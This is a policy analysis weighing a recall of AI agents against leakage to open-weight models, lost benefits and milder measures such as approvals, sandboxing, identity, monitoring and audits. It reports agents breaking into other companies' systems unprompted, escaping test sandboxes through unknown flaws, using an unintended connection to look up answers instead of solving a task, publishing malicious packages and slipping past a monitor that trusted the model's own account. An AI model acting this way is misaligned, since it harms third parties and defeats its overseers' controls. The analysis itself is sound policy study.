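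The capability definition covers home-made scripts, but the maker of such a script is whoever wrote it, perhaps a student, and officials can't pursue thousands of students. The company that hosts the model can refuse to serve these scripts if it can detect them.

New laws in California and New York avoid some of these problems by putting the main duties on large developers, whatever kind of system they sell. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this could miss very capable agents from smaller companies. The most workable recall order would probably combine the two approaches by describing the capability and making the large companies that host models responsible for refusing to support it. These companies would have to check customers' requests for signs of agent use and would block some harmless requests by mistake, as Anthropic's new classifier did after June.

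### Where the customers would go

Leakage is the share of agent use that would move to products the recall doesn't reach. The most obvious destination is open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index of capabilities, the gap was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

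The gap in hacking ability, which matters most for the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere, seems to be somewhat wider. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

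A lag of a few months would protect people only during a short recall. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, and if agents stayed off the market that long, open-weight models would probably overtake the recalled ones. The lag might lengthen if open-weight developers had been training on the recalled models' answers and could no longer get them. But in AISI's tests of narrow hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 already performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of which broke into third parties' systems in January. AISI was measuring ability, so GLM-5.2 may not share the tendency to break in unprompted, but if it does, nobody can recall it.

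These comparisons are also less informative about agents than about models. The newsletter Interconnects notes that testers usually run each model in a simple loop, while developers train their models to work in full scaffolds such as Claude Code. So the practical gap between a paid agent and a free one could be wider or narrower than the published figures indicate.

Customers care more about whether the substitute is good enough, and by August it often was. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They thought this was new, writing that nobody used the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a stir in January 2025.

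The scaffold is even easier to replace than the model. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers with a model of their choice, became hugely popular within about a week in early 2026. Marcus's *Moltbook won't save you* (UnHerd, 2026) describes a journalist whose OpenClaw assistant operated his email, lights and music, and reports a warning from the security researcher Nathan Hamiel that users were giving the program their passwords and databases. An earlier agent, AutoGPT, lost its audience because it got stuck in loops, made things up and cost a lot to run. Those faults came largely from the model, so better models have made free scaffolds a serious alternative.

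A recall could disrupt OpenClaw without any action against its users, because the companies that host closed models could refuse its requests. An order to withdraw the program would achieve little, since its code is public and anyone can keep a copy. People who run it with an open-weight model on rented chips still depend on a cloud company, but those who run both at home don't depend on any company. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a home computer caught up with the performance of leading models within a year or less.

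American policy has mostly left this gap open. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) recounts a television interview in which Lieu said that his bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people who download a model can change whatever they like, so the company that released it can't fix their copies. He didn't rule out including them in an alert system later. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly didn't cover them either.

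Extending a recall to open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. But open-weight models also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

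A recall is harder to enforce against foreign companies that host their own models. Alibaba can switch off the Qwen models it offers through its own servers, but an American official can't make it do so. Washington could forbid American businesses to use a foreign service and tell app stores to remove it, and most businesses would obey. Individuals are harder to stop. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, more people there turned to tools for getting around such blocks. Governments have more power over foreign companies that would lose revenue by disobeying. Most of the agents on sale in Europe come from American companies, which would probably obey an order from Brussels to protect their European revenue.

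### If most agents depend on a few companies

Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could disable them, including many that other companies sell. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He is right that no single switch could stop every agent, but a handful of companies runs the leading models, which is not true of the internet.

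This is the best available evidence that use is concentrated, but it counts products, not how much people use them. The selection also favours large companies. For instance, an agent could qualify through its maker's billion-dollar valuation, and the index left out anything that takes programming skill to set up, so home-made agents don't appear. It describes the market at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and GLM-5.3 existed. There seem to be no public figures for the share of all agent activity that passes through the three companies.

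Even if the share is very high, the benefit of a recall depends on what customers do next. Let *c* be the share of the total hazard from customers' agents that comes from services under the order. Let *m* be the share of their use that moves to other agents, and let *r* be how hazardous that use is there, compared with before. The recall then removes this share of the hazard:

*c* × (1 − *m* × *r*)

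Suppose that *c* is 90% and a quarter of the use that the recall stops moves elsewhere. If the substitutes are as hazardous as the recalled agents, the recall removes about two-thirds of the hazard. If they are twice as hazardous, it removes 45%. If they are four times as hazardous, it removes none, and if they are more hazardous than that, it increases the total hazard. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an imperfectly enforced recall can still be worthwhile, and that the amount of leakage alone doesn't determine whether it is.

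There is reason to expect *m* to be modest. The woman who wanted a refund for her kettle is unlikely to set up her own agent and would probably go back to writing emails. Programmers would switch much more readily, and they tend to run agents for hours at a time, so the share of use that moves could be much larger than the share of people who move. An order against one company would shift the most use, because its customers could move to a rival, as they could in June.

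The value of *r* is more troubling for supporters of a recall. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable, which should make a break-in less likely to succeed. But whoever runs one can leave out the filters and monitors, and no developer is watching for trouble or able to stop it. If leaving out these protections made an agent a hundred times as hazardous, as OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's protections might suggest, a recall would do more harm than good once slightly more than 1% of use had moved to unprotected agents.

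That calculation almost certainly overstates the danger. OpenAI's figure comes from a test designed around hacking, and an agent that sorts invoices has far fewer occasions to attack anything. People who run their own agents can also add protections. The calculation is still a strong argument against recalling the best-protected agents while leaving the others alone. The case for recalling agents that companies sell with few safeguards is much stronger, because their customers could hardly switch to anything less safe.

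### Agents inside the laboratories

None of this affects the agents that developers run for themselves, which were involved in most of the serious incidents. OpenAI could fully comply with a recall by withdrawing every agent it sells and still rerun the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that addresses this more closely. A user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' sessions to get more computing power. The developer shuts the model down and cancels further training. It also urges other companies to keep every existing model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as this one off the internet until someone has designed a test for such behaviour. Such a restriction, like an order under the FRONTIER Act, would apply to a model wherever it runs, including on the developer's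 own machines. But while customers notice when a product is shut off, an official who wants to know what a laboratory is running internally has to rely on the company's records or on an auditor with access to them.

A product recall could still change what happens inside the laboratories, because a company that can't sell its agents until it has fixed them has a strong financial reason to fix how it trains them. But the company could also use the computing power that had served customers to run more agents of its own. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 was too short to show which effect would be larger.

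## What a recall would cost, and the objection about innovation

In a recall, people would lose the benefits their agents provide beyond those of whatever they would use instead. Nobody measures this loss directly. Companies publish their revenue and researchers measure code output, but both figures can be far from the actual loss.

Suppose an agent is worth $50 a month to a shop owner, who pays $20 for it, and the developer spends $15 running it. A recall costs her $30 and the developer $5, so the total loss is $35 a month. The total doesn't include the developer's lost $20 of revenue, because the shop owner keeps that money. The loss is smaller if she can use a chatbot for part of the job.

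A product can be worth far more to its users than it earns in revenue. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month for between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50, but half would have accepted about $11 or less, so a minority of users account for most of the value. The total for all 115 million users is $172 billion a year, or about $14 billion a month. By July the estimate on the researchers' tracker, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, had reached $183 billion. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate that the tools earned $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide in all of 2025.

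Those users were answering a hypothetical question, mostly about chatbots, which would stay on sale after a recall of agents. The estimate also leaves out any gains to businesses.

### What businesses get from agents

Large companies are taking up agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

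But only 37% of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, and about 6% reported a large effect. The survey question covered every kind of AI, and more than twice as many organisations have scaled chatbots as agents, so the share that profits from agents is probably lower. Profit can understate AI's benefits, though, because competition may force companies to pass savings on to their customers. Most respondents (80%) also said AI had made them personally more productive.

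Nearly a third said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. The software it built would keep running after a recall, but the organisation would have to find people to maintain it.

### Code written and software used

The best measurements come from programming. Most are counts of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that someone normally reviews before merging.

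*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output by only 46%, and they regard this company as an upper bound for the industry. The company set no limit on AI spending, and its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Reviewers could not keep up, so the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The researchers found no sign that developers were splitting up their work to hit the target, but they did not measure what the extra code was worth.

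Microsoft's experience is a better guide to what a recall would remove, because its engineers already had AI help in their code editors when they got agents such as Claude Code. According to Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. (The editors had an agent mode too, so a broad recall could cost Microsoft somewhat more than this.)

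Much of the extra code never reaches a user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at each stage of production using data on more than 100,000 developers. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). This is probably because people still have to review, test and launch what the AI writes, and they haven't become much faster at it.

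Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raises releases by 10% on its own, and agents that work alongside the developer add another 20%. A recall that spared autocomplete would therefore cut these developers' releases by about a sixth. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because such agents cannot release software directly.

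Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but their total use had not, and a growing share had hardly any users. On this evidence, the public would lose very little if coding agents disappeared for a few months. But the data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said they were building.

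### What happened when access stopped

Governments have interrupted access to AI tools twice in ways that researchers could study. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian developers with others in Austria and France after Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a software release fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2% for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

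Later work found similar results. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%, and notes that the true effect was probably larger because some Italians in the data got around the block and kept using ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

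The second interruption was the withdrawal of Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used the model during its first three days on sale. They opened about five pull requests a day during the suspension, roughly the same as before and after it. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This share was unlikely to change much, because developers merged almost everything, usually approving their own work.

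Three-quarters of these developers' pull requests during the suspension named Opus 4.8, so Hua's result shows that withdrawing one model has little effect when another nearly as good is available. A recall of all general-purpose agents would remove that fallback too. Nobody has observed the effects of such a recall, but the Microsoft and Demirer estimates suggest that developers would notice the loss.

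### The innovation objection

The Trump administration opposes most restrictions on AI because it wants to protect innovation. AP reports that the president regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation that the administration considers overly burdensome, according to The Standard.

The innovation objection combines claims about four things that a recall would affect differently: how quickly people learn to use and repair agents, how American developers fare against Chinese ones, how much investors put in, and how well defenders can protect computer networks.

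#### Learning from use

The best evidence that people need time to get the most out of these tools comes from He and colleagues. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first adopted AI and kept growing with use, roughly doubling after nine months. A developer who loses six months of practice would reach that point six months late. The researchers acknowledge that part of this pattern may be reverse causation, because developers who produce more code also accumulate more use of AI.

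The makers also learn from use, because customers put agents into situations that no tester would think of. But while their agents were off the market, the makers could search the records they already have of customers' sessions.

The claim is stronger for repairs. Waymo's school-bus fix shows that a maker can believe a repair has worked and find out otherwise on the road. Customers eventually have to use the repaired agent, which is a good reason to return agents gradually but not to keep selling them unrepaired.

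#### Chinese developers

Critics of a slowdown warn that it could weaken American competitiveness, The Standard reports. They were responding to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop companies from training advanced models. A recall would not stop training, so an American laboratory could keep improving its models and sell the better ones when its agents returned to the market.

The recall would still cost the laboratories revenue that helps pay for training, and it would give their customers a reason to try Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Hua's data also suggest that customers don't automatically come back. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of its early users' pull requests during its first three days, but in only 27% after it returned. Some of that drop is surely novelty wearing off, and most of these users had moved to another Anthropic model rather than a Chinese one.

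How much this matters depends mostly on the length of the recall. American developers could probably win back customers after a few weeks. If the recall lasted a year and businesses rebuilt their systems around Chinese models, winning them back would be much harder, and they would be running agents that no American regulator could recall. The objection is therefore persuasive against a long recall with no clear end, but much less so against a short one.

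#### Investment

Investors fund AI companies based on what they expect the companies to earn over many years. A halt of known length costs a few months of those earnings. If nobody can say what would end a recall, investors have to allow for it never ending, so the lack of an exit condition could do more damage than the recall itself.

Studies of medical technology suggest that a safety scare can either discourage innovation or redirect it. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied the aftermath of lawsuits by patients harmed by jaw implants against the companies that supplied the raw materials. Suppliers earned little from implants and faced huge legal risks, so several stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a cloud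 company or a bank that blocked agents because the legal risk outweighed the income.

The same economists found nearly the opposite in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021). In 2009 American hospitals discovered that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. After the publicity, companies patented more ways of reducing radiation and brought more new products to market.

Neither case involved removing a whole class of products from sale, so they offer only indirect evidence about a recall. The scanner makers knew what a safer product would look like and could expect hospitals to pay for it, whereas the suppliers of implant materials could protect themselves only by leaving the market. Agent developers fall between the two, since they know how to build better filters but not how to train out the underlying fault.

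#### Cyber defence

The June withdrawal interrupted security teams' search for flaws, and a recall of agents would interrupt it again. Attackers would still have open-weight models, so defenders who had to install every fix by hand would be at a disadvantage.

This is a strong argument for an exemption. Much of the work is reading an organisation's own code, which an agent can do on a closed network. Marcus's October proposal would not have covered such agents. Officials can also approve particular users, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5.

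But an exemption would have its own drawback. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, so officials would be leaving one of the models with the worst records available to people who intend to hack with it, even if for good purposes.

### How a recall might help the industry

Supporters of a recall can answer that it would keep cautious companies from falling behind their rivals. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* describes a coordination problem in which no company can pause alone without letting its rivals get ahead. More than 1,000 researchers and executives at leading AI companies have signed statements, such as "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help coordinate a slowdown. They are mainly worried about the pace of research, but Bernstein makes the same point about products when discussing companion bots.

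A recall removes the penalty only among the companies it covers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had to stop, none would fall behind the others, but all three would lose ground to Z.ai and to anyone running an open-weight model at home.

A recall can also protect trust in a product. In 1982 someone in the Chicago area put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and killed seven people. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of around $100 million. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market collapsed, but it largely recovered within about a year, after the company introduced packaging that would show if someone had tampered with it. Customers could see the new packaging, but an agent's customers would have to trust the maker or an auditor that the agent no longer breaks into computer systems.

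A recall could address public unease about AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But that doesn't mean they distrust the agents on sale, and nobody knows whether a recall would reassure people or convince them that the products were worse than they thought.

The last reply is that a serious accident could bring much harsher limits than a recall would. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany permanently shut eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months, although the accident had happened in Japan, and it closed the last of the others in 2023. AI already has organised opponents who could use an accident to press for similar limits. In early December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. A developer that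 expects a serious accident with its agents might reasonably prefer to lose six months of sales now. One that thinks an accident unlikely would see only the lost sales, so this reply is most likely to persuade people who are already worried.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula brings the costs and benefits together. A recall pays for itself if

(1 − *L*) × Δ*p* × *H* > *B* × *T*

where

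- *L* is leakage, the share of agent use that moves elsewhere;
- Δ*p* is how much the recall would cut the probability of a severe accident if nothing leaked;
- *H* is the cost of that accident;
- *B* is the benefit people lose each month;
- *T* is the length of the recall in months.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a severe accident would cost $1 trillion, and that a six-month recall would cost $10 billion a month in lost benefits and move 40% of use elsewhere. The recall would cost $60 billion in total. This leakage reduces the loss used to calculate the recall's benefit from $1 trillion to $600 billion, so the recall is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the accident by more than 10 percentage points. Without leakage, the threshold would be 6 percentage points.

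The answer changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Cost of accident | Benefit lost per month | Months | Leakage | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 6 | 40% | More than 10 points |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 6 | None | More than 6 points |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | 6 | 40% | More than 2 points |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 20, as for the 737 MAX | 40% | More than 33 points |
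| $100 billion | $10 billion | 6 | 40% | Impossible, since it would have to exceed 100 points |

### Which inputs are known

The monthly benefit *B* is the easiest input to estimate, but every available figure measures something slightly different from it. The $14 billion a month from Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers all generative AI tools and leaves out businesses. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that American workers said generative AI saved them 2.16% of all working hours in early 2026. If American employees earn around $15 trillion a year, including benefits, that time is worth about $27 billion a month. This figure also includes chatbots, and it partly overlaps with the $14 billion because some people in the first survey valued their AI tools for the time they save at work.

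The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, who together earn very roughly $20 billion a month. If agents raised the value of their work by a fifth, a recall would cost about $4 billion a month from programming alone. But this assumes that extra releases are as useful as existing ones, which evidence from the app marketplaces gives reason to doubt. With other users included, $10 billion a month for all American agents looks possible but rather high.

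The cost of an accident, *H*, is much less certain. The most expensive cyberattack so far is usually said to be NotPetya, which Russian military hackers spread in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and which a White House assessment put at about $10 billion. A six-month recall that cost $60 billion could not pay for itself by preventing another NotPetya, even if the attack were otherwise certain. The same applies at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage, $1 billion. Preventing a certain accident of that size would justify less than two days of such a recall. (An order under that bill would apply to one developer's model, so it would cost much less.)

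The economic case for recalling every agent therefore depends on the possibility of disasters far larger than any cyberattack on record. Such disasters could conceivably happen, for example if thousands of agents damaged the software that banks and hospitals share, but we have no past cases from which to estimate their cost.

Nobody knows Δ*p* either. It covers only accidents that customers' agents would cause and that this recall would prevent, so it excludes accidents that start inside the laboratories. Amodei's 2025 estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly can't be used for Δ*p*, because he was talking about AI as a whole over the long term.

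### What the formula leaves out

The time period matters as much as any of the inputs. If agents come back after six months with the same fault, the recall reduces the risk only for those six months. To cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the chance of a trillion-dollar accident in that half year would have to be at least one in ten, which is an extreme claim. If the recall leads to a lasting repair, its benefits continue after the agents return, and a reduction of about 2 points a year for five years would be enough. The calculation depends heavily on whether taking agents off the market would get them repaired.

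The formula also assumes that the substitutes are as dangerous as the recalled agents. If the 40% of use that moves elsewhere becomes twice as dangerous, the recall loses 80% of its effect, and the required cut in probability rises from 10 points to 30.

Opponents of a recall can easily miss that someone who switches to another agent keeps at least part of the benefit. *B* should therefore count only what people lose after switching. If the substitutes were just as useful and just as dangerous, leakage of 40% would reduce both sides of the formula by 40%, and the threshold would go back to 6 points. Subtracting leakage from the safety benefit while counting every agent's full value as lost makes the recall look worse than it is.

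A single figure for *H* leaves out harm that falls short of catastrophe. An agent that deletes a photographer's files does far less damage than a catastrophe would, but thousands of such losses would add up, and a recall would prevent them too. The formula counts a dollar of harm to a stranger as equal to a dollar of convenience for a customer, although only the customer chose the risk. It has no term for deaths, unless someone puts a price on them. It also leaves out what investigators would learn during a pause, as they learned about the size of Tysabri's risk while the drug was suspended, and the accidents that defenders' agents would have prevented.

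Finally, the formula compares a recall with leaving agents on sale as they are. If developers could get most of the same reduction in risk by using better filters or requiring approval for risky actions, only the remaining reduction would count in the recall's favour. Suppose a recall would cut the probability of an accident by 12 percentage points, enough to justify it on the invented figures, but filters costing almost nothing would cut it by 9. The recall's $60 billion cost would then buy only 3 more points, far too few to justify it.

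## Would lesser measures be enough?

When a public authority restricts what people or companies may do, the EU's Court of Justice asks whether the restriction is proportionate. It considers whether the measure helps to achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), whether something less burdensome would achieve that aim equally well (necessity), and whether the burden is too great for the aim even if nothing milder would do (balance).

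In a leading case from 1990, drug makers challenged a European ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, arguing that it was unnecessary because information and advice would calm consumers' worries. The court upheld the ban because judges overturn a legislature's choice on such matters only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Developers fighting a recall would probably make a similar argument to the drug makers'.

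A recall is a suitable way to prevent harm by customers' agents, though not attacks that start in a laboratory's own tests. It is harder to show that a recall is necessary. An authority can reject a milder measure that would leave more of the danger in place, but it must consider whether several milder measures together would be enough.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Nobody knows how often customers' agents overstep, so an authority would have to apply the test without the most important number. It could still act under the precautionary principle. Governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. European courts apply a similar idea to health. In 2002, one upheld a ban on feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to farm animals, although scientists had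 not proved that the practice made human infections harder to treat. The judges required more than a purely hypothetical risk, and the risk from agents meets that condition because models on sale have broken into real companies.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction and regulation both carry risks. A regulator who must avoid anything that might cause serious harm can't leave agents on sale, since one might break into a hospital's computers. But the regulator can't recall them either, since hospitals would lose agents that find flaws in their networks while attackers kept theirs. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to favor one choice only when people ignore the risks of the other. But when nobody can estimate the probability of a possible catastrophe, he would let regulators give extra weight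 to the worst outcome, as long as they also consider the precaution's burdens and the new dangers it creates.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, put the objection more bluntly in September, when he was talking about state moratoriums on data centres. "A pause is not a safeguard," he said, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, because a moratorium doesn't create a kill switch or list the agents already on a hospital's network. The argument is weaker against a recall, because a company would have to build the safeguard before it could sell the product again.

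### Approval by a person

The mildest measure is to have the software running the agent wait for a person's approval before the agent pays, deletes something or writes to a stranger. This can catch mistakes that a user would recognise at a glance, such as deleting a photographer's files.

Asking for permission works less well when the agent asks often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody reads them, but someone who almost always says yes will eventually approve something they shouldn't. The wording matters too, since the Australian who wanted a gym class might well have approved a request to "complete the booking".

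Human approval is also hard to scale. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. He also said that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Approval therefore makes most sense for a short list of actions that are hard to undo.

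### Narrow permissions and JPMorgan's ban

Permissions don't depend on anyone paying attention when an agent acts. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the fintech company Embat, compares them to the mandates businesses already use to let other people operate their bank accounts, which set limits, require dual approvals and record who authorised what. In ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), he proposes giving agents a "digital mandate" of this kind instead of open-ended credentials.

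JPMorgan Chase has set a much tighter limit. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in just any outside agent, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it already blocked outside agents from operating retail customers' accounts, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. An agent can still read some data, such as a balance, through a connector like Plaid that holds the customer's login. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that agents can't send money or pay bills, and that the bank has given no date for safeguards that would change this.

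JPMorgan's ban is close to a recall from one kind of work. The bank can impose it without a developer's help, and customers can still use their agents for everything else. JPMorgan also has a commercial reason for the ban. Investors worry that agents will move savings out of low-interest accounts, and the bank is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, that moves customers' money to earn more. The security concern may still be valid, but this commercial interest is a reason not to treat the ban as a neutral judgment of how dangerous agents are.

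The ban is also hard to enforce against an agent that logs in as its user. Nine days after Dimon spoke, Axios described JPMorgan and other banks as racing to contain agents in their systems. According to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says*, some agents had contacted bank call centres. Permissions are least effective against an agent that obtains access nobody gave it.

### No open internet access

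Limiting an agent to approved sites prevents it from attacking others. Several cases from the summer support this measure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and breached another company's systems. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used an unintended connection to look up answers on GitHub instead of solving its task. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) observes that in several such cases the model exploited an accidental opening and had no malicious objective.

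A rule against internet access works only if the isolation behind it holds. OpenAI tried to keep its test agents off the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them and got out. The Secure AI Development Act, a Senate bill from Mark Warner of Virginia, would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). That would address the laboratory incidents more directly than any product recall.

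Restricting an agent's access affects customers more for some tasks than for others. An agent can tidy a spreadsheet just as well without the internet, but a browser agent limited to ten sites can't do most of what people buy it for.

### Identities for agents

If websites and banks could recognise an agent and see who runs it, they could refuse it or contact its operator. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, with hundreds of malicious packages, and the site had to stop accepting new accounts. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). With a working identity system, researchers would not have had to infer who ran the agents from such clues, provided that the agents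 had used it.

Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, want standards for this in their Stop Rogue AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write guidance on checking agents' actions and keeping tamper-proof logs, and organisations would maintain a continuous inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Gottheimer is therefore exaggerating when he says the bill puts a driver's licence on every agent in the country.

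Warner's AI AGENT Act goes further, but it would also give people the right to appoint an agent and make large online platforms let it in. In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. The agent would have to follow its user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep real-time records, and users could revoke its authority, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules, which would shut its agents out of the large platforms. Registration would amount to a licence the government could take away, like the permits California suspended at Cruise.

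The bill would therefore limit bans like Amazon's, which keeps unauthorised agents off its site. It might also limit JPMorgan's, since the summary lists online banking among the uses, but that depends on whether a bank counts as a large online platform. A platform could still refuse an agent on security grounds if it published its reasons and gave the provider a chance to fix the problem.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out two large gaps in the bill. The bill assumes that agents access a platform separately from human users, so it doesn't cover agents that control a user's browser and pass for the user. It also doesn't settle who pays when a registered agent exceeds its authority or follows a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or message that the agent treats as an instruction. Identifying the agent wouldn't help in the second case, because the agent is who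 it claims to be.

### Monitoring and kill switches

Monitoring means recording what an agent does and having a person or another model check for problems while the agent works. The best evidence for it comes from the companies' replays, in which filters and reviews by a second model caught most of the known attacks.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants the controls kept outside the model. In a post on 10 October, he recommended assuming from the start that a model is compromised and keeping tamper-proof records that people can read, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own account of what it did. (One of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's own account.) He also supports a kill switch, which he compares to an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task (The Indian Express, *Satya Nadella's AI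 safety plan*, 2026).

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks a kill switch is "not enough", FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports. He doesn't oppose having one. According to Antena 3's *„Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur*, he wants companies to monitor advanced models and record exactly what people do with them, because he considers malicious users the urgent danger and runaway AI a later one.

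Both men want thorough records, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. The Hugging Face attack supports Gates's doubts about the switch, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run after the June alarm but saw no need to. The attack also counts against his ranking of the dangers, because nobody had told the agents to break in.

### Audits and the White House accord

An independent auditor can check whether monitoring works and whether staff act on the alarms. Outside audit is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American response so far. President Trump and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

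- technical controls, including controls that keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes what the others find.

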